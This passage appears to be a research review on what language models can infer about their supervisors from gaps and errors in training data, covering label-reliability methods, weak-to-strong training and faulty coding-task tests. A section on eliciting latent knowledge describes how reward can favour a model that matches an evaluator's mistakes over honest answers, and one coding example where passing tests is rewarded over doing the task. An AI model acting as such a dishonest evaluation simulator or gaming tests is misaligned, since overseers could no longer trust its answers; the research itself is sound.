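Both the judges and GPT-4o made better use of an absence when given a list of the possible alternatives, which were facts for the judges and number properties for GPT-4o. Similarly, the younger children in Gweon and Asaba's experiment rated an incomplete teacher lower only after seeing a complete demonstration. Somebody who uses a model to look for gaps in a training set should therefore give it a list of topics and ask about each one, instead of asking what is missing.

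A model that scores low on these tests may still learn from a gap in its training data. Fu and colleagues asked for the exact lines missing from one document. A model trained on thousands of support answers that omit customs duties can be affected by the omission without naming the topic or comparing the answers with a complete list. It can become less likely to produce answers on that topic in the team's style, because training never raised the probability of such answers.

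### Deciding whether an absence means anything

If a title is missing from a conference's complete index, the conference has no such paper, but if it is only missing from 20 search results, the paper may still exist. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote 2,500 pairs of records. Both records in a pair had the same question and the same facts, none of which made the answer "yes". One record covered everything the question asked about, so the right answer was "no". The other was partial, or complete only for something narrower, such as one track of the conference, so the right answer was "unknown".

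They tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B, with seven prompts. In each cell below, the first number is how often the model wrongly answered "no", and the second is how often it wrongly answered "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule explained | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
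| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Describe what the question and record cover, then decide | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 25% / 4% | 18% / 7% | 40% / 2% |

Without the rule, all three models were more likely to infer too much from an absence than too little. Explaining the rule and adding reasoning usually helped, but other changes often reduced one error while increasing the other. For example, a second look cut Qwen's false "no" answers to 9% but raised its false "unknown" answers to 42%.

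The models had much more trouble with partial records than the averages show. The next table shows how often the models answered both records in a pair correctly when one was complete and the other partial. The prompt explained the rule and asked for reasoning.

| How the text indicates what the record covers | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it directly | 95% | 100% | 99% |
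| Paraphrases it, for example as "the official registry" | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Only through the type of source | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| Also mentions a complete source that does not settle the question | 33% | 76% | 62% |

The models rarely recognised that a record was partial when only the type of source showed it. In the main tests of such records, they correctly answered "unknown" 0% to 28% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, but they were right about the matching complete records at least 82% of the time. When Min and colleagues asked the models to describe what each record covered, the first mistake was most often in that description rather than in the final decision.

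The problem also appeared with real conference proceedings. With the rule and reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time when they saw all the titles from one of two collections. When they saw only some of the titles from each, Qwen did so 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

The test allows only two answers, so its scores make some of these errors look less reasonable than they are. Suppose a conference has a 50% chance of including a paper with a certain title. If a list of a random 90% of the conference's titles omits it, the chance falls to 9%, and "probably not" is a sensible belief. If the list holds only 20% of the titles, the chance is still 44%. A model that answers "no" is wrong by the rule in both cases, but its mistake is much worse with the shorter list.

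Training sets rarely state what they cover, so they resemble the records that these models handled worst. If a team that understood customs duties would still rarely write about them, 100 answers that omit the topic should barely lower a learner's confidence that the team understands it. A model that treated those answers as a complete record of what the team knows would conclude that it knows nothing about customs duties. Models may therefore overestimate a teacher's ignorance as well as underestimate it, though nobody has shown that larger models overestimate it as often.

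### Working out what somebody else knows

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer ignorance from something a person did not do. A learner moves through a network of circles worth different numbers of points, knowing only some of the links and taking the best path it can. The model sees all the links and the learner's path, then reveals one link to help the learner earn more points.

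In one example from the instructions, the learner passes through circle 5 and continues to circle 8, which is worth 1 point. Circle 5 also has links to circle 7, worth 3 points, and circle 9, worth nothing. A learner who knew about the link to 7 would have used it, so this learner must not know about it. The learner would have ignored the link to 9 either way, so the path gives no evidence about whether the learner knows that link. If the model first gave the learner a 50% chance of knowing each link, the chance would fall to 0% for the link to 7 and stay at 50% for the link to 9. The same calculation applies to a teacher who leaves out a topic.

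Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually giving each model 30 to 40 runs of 40 problems. They compared the models' choices with several possible strategies, such as always revealing the links between the most valuable circles. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal Bayesian teacher that infers which links the learner is missing. People varied more, and some relied on simpler rules.

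In a second experiment, the models first had to mark three links that the learner probably did not know. Their choices were sensible, but unlike people, the models did not reliably teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could match the ideal teacher by using learned shortcuts, without representing what the learner knows. They also told the models in the instructions that the learner always takes the best path it knows, whereas somebody reading a training set has no such guarantee about the team that wrote it.

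*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models act on what others know. In one scenario, a teammate sees somebody put a ball in a box and then leaves the room. While the teammate is away, somebody moves the ball and puts a banana in the box. The teammate will have to name what is in the box to score a point, and the model can give up half a point to tell them. It should do so only if the teammate would otherwise answer wrong.

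Of the 28 models, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Some newer ones matched the ten human participants at judging what others knew. Ackerman found that these models did worse when a character's knowledge changed more often, but not consistently worse when the story merely contained more events, which suggests they were tracking what each character knew. No model was clearly better than chance at recognising that it lacked information itself, unless it could reason in writing first.

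By contrast, *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) found that most leading models performed close to random, and far below people, at predicting what characters would do given their knowledge and at noticing when characters knew something they had no way of knowing. The two studies used different tasks, which could explain part of the disagreement. Differences in the models tested and in whether they reasoned in writing could also explain part of it, since both strongly affected Ackerman's results.

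### Testing the whole inference

The last two studies mostly required models to track who had seen or heard what. None of the experiments asked a model to infer what a teacher knows from the teacher's choice of examples. The customs case could test this, because we already know the ideal answers. The prompt would contain the 100 answers, the starting belief, and the rates from the earlier calculation that used the log of customers' questions.

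An ideal reader who has not seen the log would be 35% sure that the team understands customs duties. After seeing it, the reader should be 80% sure if the log contains no customs questions and 30% sure if it contains ten that the team skipped. A model that answers 35% every time is ignoring the log, and one that answers close to 0% every time is treating the dataset as a complete record. A second version could omit any mention of customs duties and ask which topics the team does not understand, to test whether the model finds the gap without help.

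Even a perfect score would not show that a model trained on the 100 answers would reach the same conclusion. The prompt tells the model to think about the team and supplies the rates it needs. Ordinary training only rewards the model for predicting the text of the answers, which it may be able to do without working out why the team never wrote about customs duties.

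## What labelling errors reveal about a supervisor

How a support team labels the examples it includes is also evidence about the team. If it answers customs questions wrongly, a learner who knows customs law can count the mistakes. A model in training has no answer key, but it can compare the labels with each other and with patterns in the rest of the data.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

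Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each grade the same 100 customer-service answers as right or wrong, and nobody knows the correct grades. All three agree on 44 answers. On the other 56, one grader disagrees with the other two: Ana on 12, Ben on 14 and Chloe on 30.

Dawid and Skene developed a procedure for such cases in medicine, where patient records contain errors and the truth may not be available (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979). *DAiSEE* (2016) uses this procedure to label video clips and describes it in four steps. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that half of the answers are right, each person grades right and wrong answers equally well, and their mistakes are independent.

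The first step takes the majority grade as correct. The second compares each person's grades with the majority, which gives estimated accuracies of 88% for Ana, 86% for Ben and 70% for Chloe. The third uses these accuracies to recalculate how likely each grade is to be correct. Where Ana alone disagrees, either Ana is wrong and the others are right, or the reverse. The odds that Ana is wrong are 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 to 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30, or about 2 to 1. The fourth step repeats the second and third, weighting each grade by its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

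| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Chloe's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when the other two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 88% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| Second round | 86% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| After several dozen rounds | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure", which fits this example. Its final answer matches Ana's rather than the other two's, because Chloe's grades have turned out to be little more informative than a coin toss.

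With three people, we can check the result by hand. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Ana and Ben agree on 74 answers, Ana and Chloe on 58, and Ben and Chloe on 56, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the left-hand side. For Ana, 2a − 1 is therefore √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so a is 0.9. Two people would not be enough, because they would give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies.

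The negative square root gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, which fit the grades just as well, so the method has to assume that the annotators do better than chance overall. For each annotator, the full version estimates a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. For example, it could show that Ben accepts many wrong answers but rarely rejects a right one. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption is that the annotators' labels are independent once the true answer is fixed.

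### Learning reliability during fine-tuning

The Dawid–Skene procedure needs several labels for each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by using the model in training as the second opinion. Their method, REALM, gives each annotator i a reliability β between 0 and 1 and treats each label y for a question Q as a mixture:

P(y | Q, i) = β P_model(y | Q) + (1 − β)/K

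where K is the number of possible answers. An annotator with β = 1 labels as the model would predict, and one with β = 0 picks at random. If an annotator's labels keep contradicting what the model learns from everyone else, a lower β fits the data better, and that annotator then has less influence on the model.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested whether the learned values match the true accuracies, using simulated annotators and five sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns of the table show how well REALM ranked the annotators in pools of 5 and 10, whose accuracy ranged from high to low. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking. The column before them covers a harder case with three annotators, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time.

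| Dataset | Possible answers | Learned β of the annotator who was right 90% of the time | Rank correlation, 5 annotators | Rank correlation, 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

With two possible answers, REALM still ranked the annotators well but badly underestimated the best one. Its estimate for that annotator, β = 0.28, implies an accuracy of 64%, since random guesses are right half the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the two parts of the formula are hardest to tell apart when there are only two answers. The simulated annotators also fit the formula badly. Even β = 0 implies 50% accuracy, so the formula cannot describe someone who is right only 10% of the time. Most of the labels in this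 test were therefore wrong in the same direction. The largest model scored 26% after ordinary fine-tuning, well below chance, and 76% with REALM.

Real annotators gave similar results. In one dataset, crowd workers had marked comments as personal attacks or not, with one label per comment. REALM reached 92.4% accuracy on it, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 84.7%. The researchers had selected the most and least accurate workers, which gave REALM more to correct. REALM made almost no difference on a dataset from trained raters of similar quality. When the unreliable annotators were in the majority, the Dawid–Skene procedure did worse than no correction. On OpenBookQA, for example, the model scored 19% with Dawid–Skene, 45% with uncorrected labels and 57% with REALM.

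REALM shows that a dataset can contain enough information to rank its annotators, but not that an ordinary model would extract it, because ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no record of who wrote which label. The basic version also rates each annotator with a single number, so it cannot represent a team that understands refunds but not customs duties.

### Mistakes that several supervisors share

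Suppose Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Chloe learned the rules from the same faulty handbook. They always give the same grade, and it is right 70% of the time. Ana then agrees with each of them on 66% of the answers. The earlier formula estimates that Ben and Chloe are 100% accurate and that Ana is 66% accurate. Comparing labels can therefore make a gap in knowledge look like expertise if enough supervisors share it.

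Labellers tend to make the same errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that human labelling errors have structure and come from ambiguous items, the habits of particular annotators, and people's own inconsistency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other models' answers. At that correlation, the ten judges are worth only about 3.5 independent ones, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

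*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was only about as useful as two independent ones. Standard methods of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through shared errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models were wrong in the same places.

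Errors can also cluster on certain tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software bugs that coding models practise on. A model reads a bug's description, writes a fix, and gets a reward if the fix passes hidden tests, which are the supervisor here. Two AI models looked for tests that might reject a correct fix, and the researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the description.

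They found such errors in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model had failed in all eight attempts had such errors, compared with 20% of those it had solved in some attempts but not all. The difference remains when counting only the errors that both AI models confirmed (68% against 13%), and when using labels from human annotators in another study (61% against 21%). Two of the researchers also looked at 45 suspicious test conditions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 required something a model could not have known.

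This clustering is partly causal, because a test that rejects correct fixes makes a task look unsolvable. With the missing requirement added to the description, the small model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

The programmers who wrote the tests knew a correct fix, but they wrote the tests to check that fix and not every other one a reader of the description might write. These errors therefore do not show that the programmers were ignorant. When a label is wrong, an auditor should ask whether the supervisor did not know the answer or did not foresee other good ones.

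Some of these errors also barely affect the model. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all eight fail. Tasks with faulty tests that the small model had never solved made up 11% of the groups of attempts but less than 1% of those that could change the model. Tasks with faulty tests that it sometimes solved made up 17% of the tasks and almost 20% of the groups that could change it. Dropping all the never-solved tasks therefore removes some faulty tasks but leaves the ones that matter for training. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original ones, while dropping the never-solved tasks produced no such gain.

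### What a stronger student corrects and inherits

In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the supervisor). Researchers use it to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that, in the 2023 study, a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. This is surprising because the training rewards the student for copying its supervisor.

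Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 refund requests and gets 100 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of request can get all 1,000 right. If the mistakes are exactly the 100 requests about customs duties, the student will learn the supervisor's wrong rule. If the supervisor mislabels only 30% of customs requests, with no pattern to which ones, the student gets them all right. But if the supervisor mislabels 60% of them, the student gets them all wrong and does worse than the supervisor.

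*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a more general version for students that learn linear functions. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how much a student can learn from it.

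Other theoretical work agrees on the broad pattern. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that a student can remove a supervisor's random variation but is limited by anything the supervisor is structurally unable to represent. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that the student's expected advantage over its supervisor depends on how much the two disagree, so a student that copies its supervisor perfectly cannot outperform it.

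*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data are plentiful, a student corrects wrong labels early in training but may get worse if training continues. In one of the settings that Zeinalpour and Najafi analyse, the student beats its supervisor only if the number of labels is in a middle range. With too few, it learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's noise. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar decline in language models.

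Which examples the supervisor labels also matters. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. If unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert, are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student, a student given enough labels does better than the supervisor. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage shrinks and can disappear, even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student only on the examples it was most confident about improved its performance.

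Labelling errors do the most harm on questions the model already gets wrong. *SIMIT* (2026) measures this overlap as the rate of wrong labels on questions the model fails minus the rate on questions it gets right. Suppose a model fails 25% of questions, and two sources each mislabel 20% of all questions. The first source's errors are spread evenly, so the measure is 0 and the model can still learn the right answers. The second source mislabels 80% of the questions the model fails and none of the others, so the measure is 0.8 and training mostly reinforces the model's mistakes.

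Without any labels known to be correct, a team cannot always tell which situation it is in. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs and identical labels from both supervisors. In the first, a student that learns from one supervisor becomes better than that supervisor, while a student that learns from the other becomes worse. In the second, the supervisors' roles are reversed. Comparing supervisors shows only how their errors differ, so it cannot reveal an error they all share, as with Ben and Chloe. A small number of answers known to be correct can show which situation the team is in.

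### When honest answers earn less reward

A model that learns a supervisor's mistakes may still hold more accurate beliefs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model to report what it believes, including about facts its developers cannot check. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. During training, an evaluator makes its best guess, and the model gets a reward if its answer matches. An evaluation simulator is a model that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to accept.

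Suppose the model must answer whether a customer owes duty on a gift from abroad, and duty is due in 90% of similar cases. One evaluator knows the rules but ticks the wrong box 20% of the time. This evaluator accepts "duty is due" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the honest answer still earns the most reward. Another evaluator believes that most gifts are exempt and accepts "duty is due" only 30% of the time, so the model earns more than twice as much reward by answering "no duty".

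Only the second evaluator makes what Friedl and colleagues call *learnable mistakes*. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.

Their first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A *robustly capable* agent gives the answer with the highest expected reward, however the circumstances change. The theorem follows because the reward depends on matching the evaluator. Where the evaluator's likely verdict differs from the truth, the highest-reward answer is one that a well-informed agent does not believe.

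The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, "tell the truth" and "match the evaluator" lead to the same answers and rewards. A training method that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others may therefore produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code works from an engineer's correct labels, then sees code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training data don't determine whether the model will report the fault or predict that the engineer would approve the code.

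Real training most clearly violates the condition of robust capability. A weak-to-strong student that corrects its supervisor's systematic errors gives up reward, so it is not robustly capable in this sense. (Ignoring random errors is compatible with the theorem, since nobody can predict them.) The coding models that Zhang and colleagues trained also fell short of robust capability. Their success rate stayed at 0.8% on the tasks with faulty tests that they had never solved before training, so they did not learn what those tests required. The first theorem therefore describes what the reward favours, which may be far from what a real model does.

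The SWE-Gym audit shows that the evaluator often makes mistakes in training, and models can learn some of them. One task requires a warning to users without specifying its wording, but the test accepts only the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the original sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. The reward therefore favours guessing what will pass the test over doing the task as described.

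The second theorem's assumption about preference is only that, for all the developers know, training could produce either kind of agent. Real training methods start from a particular model and favour some solutions over others, and honesty may be among those they favour. The theorem shows that developers cannot be certain of honesty without knowing more about what their method favours, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator. It also covers only feedback that depends on the model's behaviour, so a method that used information from inside the model might avoid the problem.

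Other assumptions matter less for a model that only answers questions. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that each question asks for one best guess. For the first theorem, they also assume that the model's answers affect only its reward, which may not be true of a model that acts in the world.

### Copying a mistake and knowing that it is one

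Two models might both answer "no duty" after training with the mistaken evaluator. The first has learned that gifts are exempt, so its answer is honest but wrong. The second has learned the correct rule from other texts and also that this evaluator believes something else, so unlike the first, it represents its supervisor's error.

Friedl and colleagues' first theorem describes the second model, because an agent that adapts perfectly to every change must have an accurate picture of the world. A real model with few other sources on customs law could easily be like the first. The evaluator can't tell which kind it is from its answers to their questions, but those answers might differ if a customs officer were going to grade them.

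Correcting a supervisor's errors does not require representing the supervisor either. A student that averages out random mistakes only has to learn the most common label for each kind of request. REALM explicitly estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it stores these estimates outside the language model and discards them after training. The estimates also include no information about what an unreliable annotator believes. A model is more likely to represent its supervisor's mistakes if it has good evidence about the right answers, can predict the wrong ones, and benefits from distinguishing the two. Descriptions of the evaluator in its training data could make that easier.

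### Removing doubtful labels

Teams often delete examples whose labels they find unreliable. If Ana, Ben and Chloe keep only the answers they all agree on, the estimated share of correct grades rises from 90% to 98%, but they lose 56 of the 100 answers. If most of those 56 are about customs duties, the dataset now has a gap there, like the one left by the supervisor who omitted the numbers near the cut-off.

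The SWE-Gym audit also reduced the collection from 2,265 tasks to 1,087. Tasks that the small model had never solved made up 54% of the pool from which the researchers drew their original sample, but only 13% of the tasks that remained after the audit. The researchers tried to repair 588 tasks instead of removing them and succeeded with 184.

Whether a deletion hides a supervisor's ignorance depends on what the learner knows. Suppose a team's 100 examples include two about customs duties, both with wrong answers. As before, the learner starts out 80% sure that the team understands customs duties. It expects a knowledgeable team to write about them in 2% of its examples and an ignorant team in 1%. Suppose also that a knowledgeable team gets 5% of customs questions wrong and an ignorant team 50%. The table shows how sure the learner is that the team understands customs duties if it does not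 know about any deletions.

| Learner | With the two wrong answers | After the team deletes both examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the customs rules | 6% | 60% |
| Does not know them | 86% | 60% |

The deletion makes the team look more competent to a learner who could have spotted the mistakes, but less competent to one who would have trusted the answers.

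## What models could learn about supervisors during training, and how to test it

Suppose the company now fine-tunes a language model on the support team's 100 answers, none of which is about customs duties. Four things have to happen before this gap can change how the model treats the team.

1. The model learns about customs duties from other texts, such as tariff tables and trade forums.
2. It learns that the team's answers never deal with customs duties.
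3. It links the gap to ignorance on the team's part, and not to cost, chance or another of the possible reasons for a gap.
4. It uses that link, for example by taking less care over customs answers that the team will grade.

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a model learns from gaps in its training data what its supervisors do not know. Researchers have studied parts of this process, mostly in work on *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that are spread across its training data and absent from the prompt.

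### Learning a subject that the team leaves out

A large model trains on far more text than its supervisors write, so it will usually have learned something about customs duties before it trains on the team's answers. It can also learn from text on related matters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models and, for each pattern, identified 60,000 sentences that helped the models learn it indirectly. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, for every pattern and every model.

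A model can still do worse at a skill missing from its training data just because it has had less practice, whatever it has concluded about the team. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers removed some or all of the training examples for particular skills, such as naming a country's capital. In one comparison, as the models' general loss fell from 2.6 nats to 1.8 (a nat is a unit of prediction error), the shortfall in a skill grew by 0.22 logits in models trained on 30% of the examples and by 1.39 logits in models trained on none. These increases correspond to factors of about 1.25 and 4 in the odds.

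### Learning what the examples cover

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can work out a fact that no single training document contains. They gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances from each of them to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Then they asked which city a code name stood for, with no distances in the prompt. Ten fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When GPT-3.5 instead saw up to 200 training examples in its prompt and could not reason in writing, it essentially failed at this task. So a model may learn a pattern in training that it misses in a prompt.

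Another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is closer to the customs case, because the models had to learn a rate. They trained each model on single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the rate, but those that had seen the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Both are old models, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

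A missing topic is harder to learn than the bias of a coin. The bias affects the words that the model is trained to predict, but developers who fine-tune on questions and answers often train the model to predict only the answers, as Treutlein and colleagues did. Learning which questions come up then does not reduce the model's loss. If the model is trained to predict the questions too, learning that a topic is missing reduces the loss only slightly. For example, if the model at first assigns a 2% probability to a question being about customs duties, learning that the true share is zero reduces its loss by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats per question. If a question and its answer together have a loss of 200 nats, that is one ten-thousandth of the total.

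Models may also draw the wrong conclusion from what their training data leaves out. English speakers say "she made me laugh" but not "she laughed me". According to the theory of *preemption*, children learn that the second form is wrong by repeatedly hearing the first where the second would have expressed the same meaning. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, using small models trained on conversations between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed either the sentences like "she made me laugh" or an equal number of other sentences with that verb, and trained five models on each version.

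Removing "she made me laugh" made "she laughed me" less likely, whereas learning by preemption should have made it more likely. The models seem to have treated the first form as support for the second, perhaps because other verbs allow both, as in "she got the water to boil" and "she boiled the water". The researchers found a weak preemption effect when they removed sentences of the first form for all verbs at once. These models had only 115 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. If they don't, a model trained on many answers about import licences might become more likely to write about customs duties in the team's style, without treating the absence of answers about customs duties as a sign of anything.

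### Linking the gap to the team

To blame the team, the model has to reason from the examples to whoever produced them. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three made-up chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. They then put sample replies in a conversation as if the model had written them, and asked it for its name.

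After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in at least 84% of runs, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It did not recognise the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels even made it less likely to name Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini recognised none of them. In a second experiment, the training data also included the sample replies, which contained more vowels in each of seven rounds. GPT-4o named Axolotl increasingly often for two rounds, then decreasingly often except for a spike in the fifth. So a model can sometimes identify a producer from the style of its output. But each chatbot had a name and a description in the training data, and its habit was visible in every reply, whereas a team's ignorance of customs duties is not visible in any single answer.

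Models can also describe their own habits without being told about them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models learned to pick the riskier of two options without seeing it labelled as risky, and could then report that they were risk-takers. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it behave harmfully and then on data that reversed the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions rated themselves.

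Such reports may contain less self-knowledge than they seem to. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The models did no better than when asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Even a correct report, such as "I never discuss customs duties", describes the model's training rather than what the team knows.

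The best evidence that training can teach a model to treat sources differently comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. The training data contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and questions about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source names. The first source's definitions always agreed with the answers to the questions, and the second source's never did.

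Next, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions from the reliable source. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different random seeds, and it was larger in bigger models. Believing one source more than the other did nothing to reduce the loss in this second stage, so a model can learn something about its sources that training does not reward at the time.

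The model in this experiment does not seem to look up where a fact came from and then decide whether to trust it. In one test, it learned more from a third source it had never seen than from the one that had proved reliable, and the researchers could not explain why. They also trained a simple classifier to identify which source had defined an alias from the model's internal activations. In the standard version of the experiment, the classifier did no better than chance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes how strongly later definitions affect the model's answers. The experiment is also about errors rather than gaps in knowledge. The unreliable source could be recognised because it contradicted other data, which a gap would not do.

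### Acting on what documents imply

A model that has linked the gap to ignorance might still not use that information. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how far background documents change what a model learns from a fixed set of examples. The models chose which of five ships to send on a trade route. Some first trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. All then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives lead to the same choice.

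When the researchers later made the motives conflict, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The models learned opposite behaviour from identical examples because they had read different documents first. By analogy, documents about a support team could change what a model learns from the same 100 answers.

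The effect was fragile. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so what a model says it values is a poor guide to what it will do. The documents about the charter also helped only partly with rules that no example demonstrated, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

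*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that examples can change behaviour on unrelated tasks. The researchers trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions were written from the point of view of someone with a certain belief about themselves, such as "I am incapable" or its opposite, "I am capable", but hardly ever named the belief. After training, the models chose replies that expressed the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question the training had not covered.

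The "incapable" models also said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones on factual questions that both versions got right when they had to answer. If examples from a hesitant support team had the same effect, the model would hesitate over customs duties because it had taken on the team's doubts, not because it had noticed that the team was unsure.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam. The models still moved towards the trained belief. One moved by 16.5 points, compared with 22.0 when the reactions were presented as its own. That model's judgements about itself, Sam and a person who never appeared in the training data changed by similar amounts. The models did not limit the belief to the person who held it, which they would need to do to conclude that the team is ignorant while they themselves are not.

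### Why training may not lead to the inference

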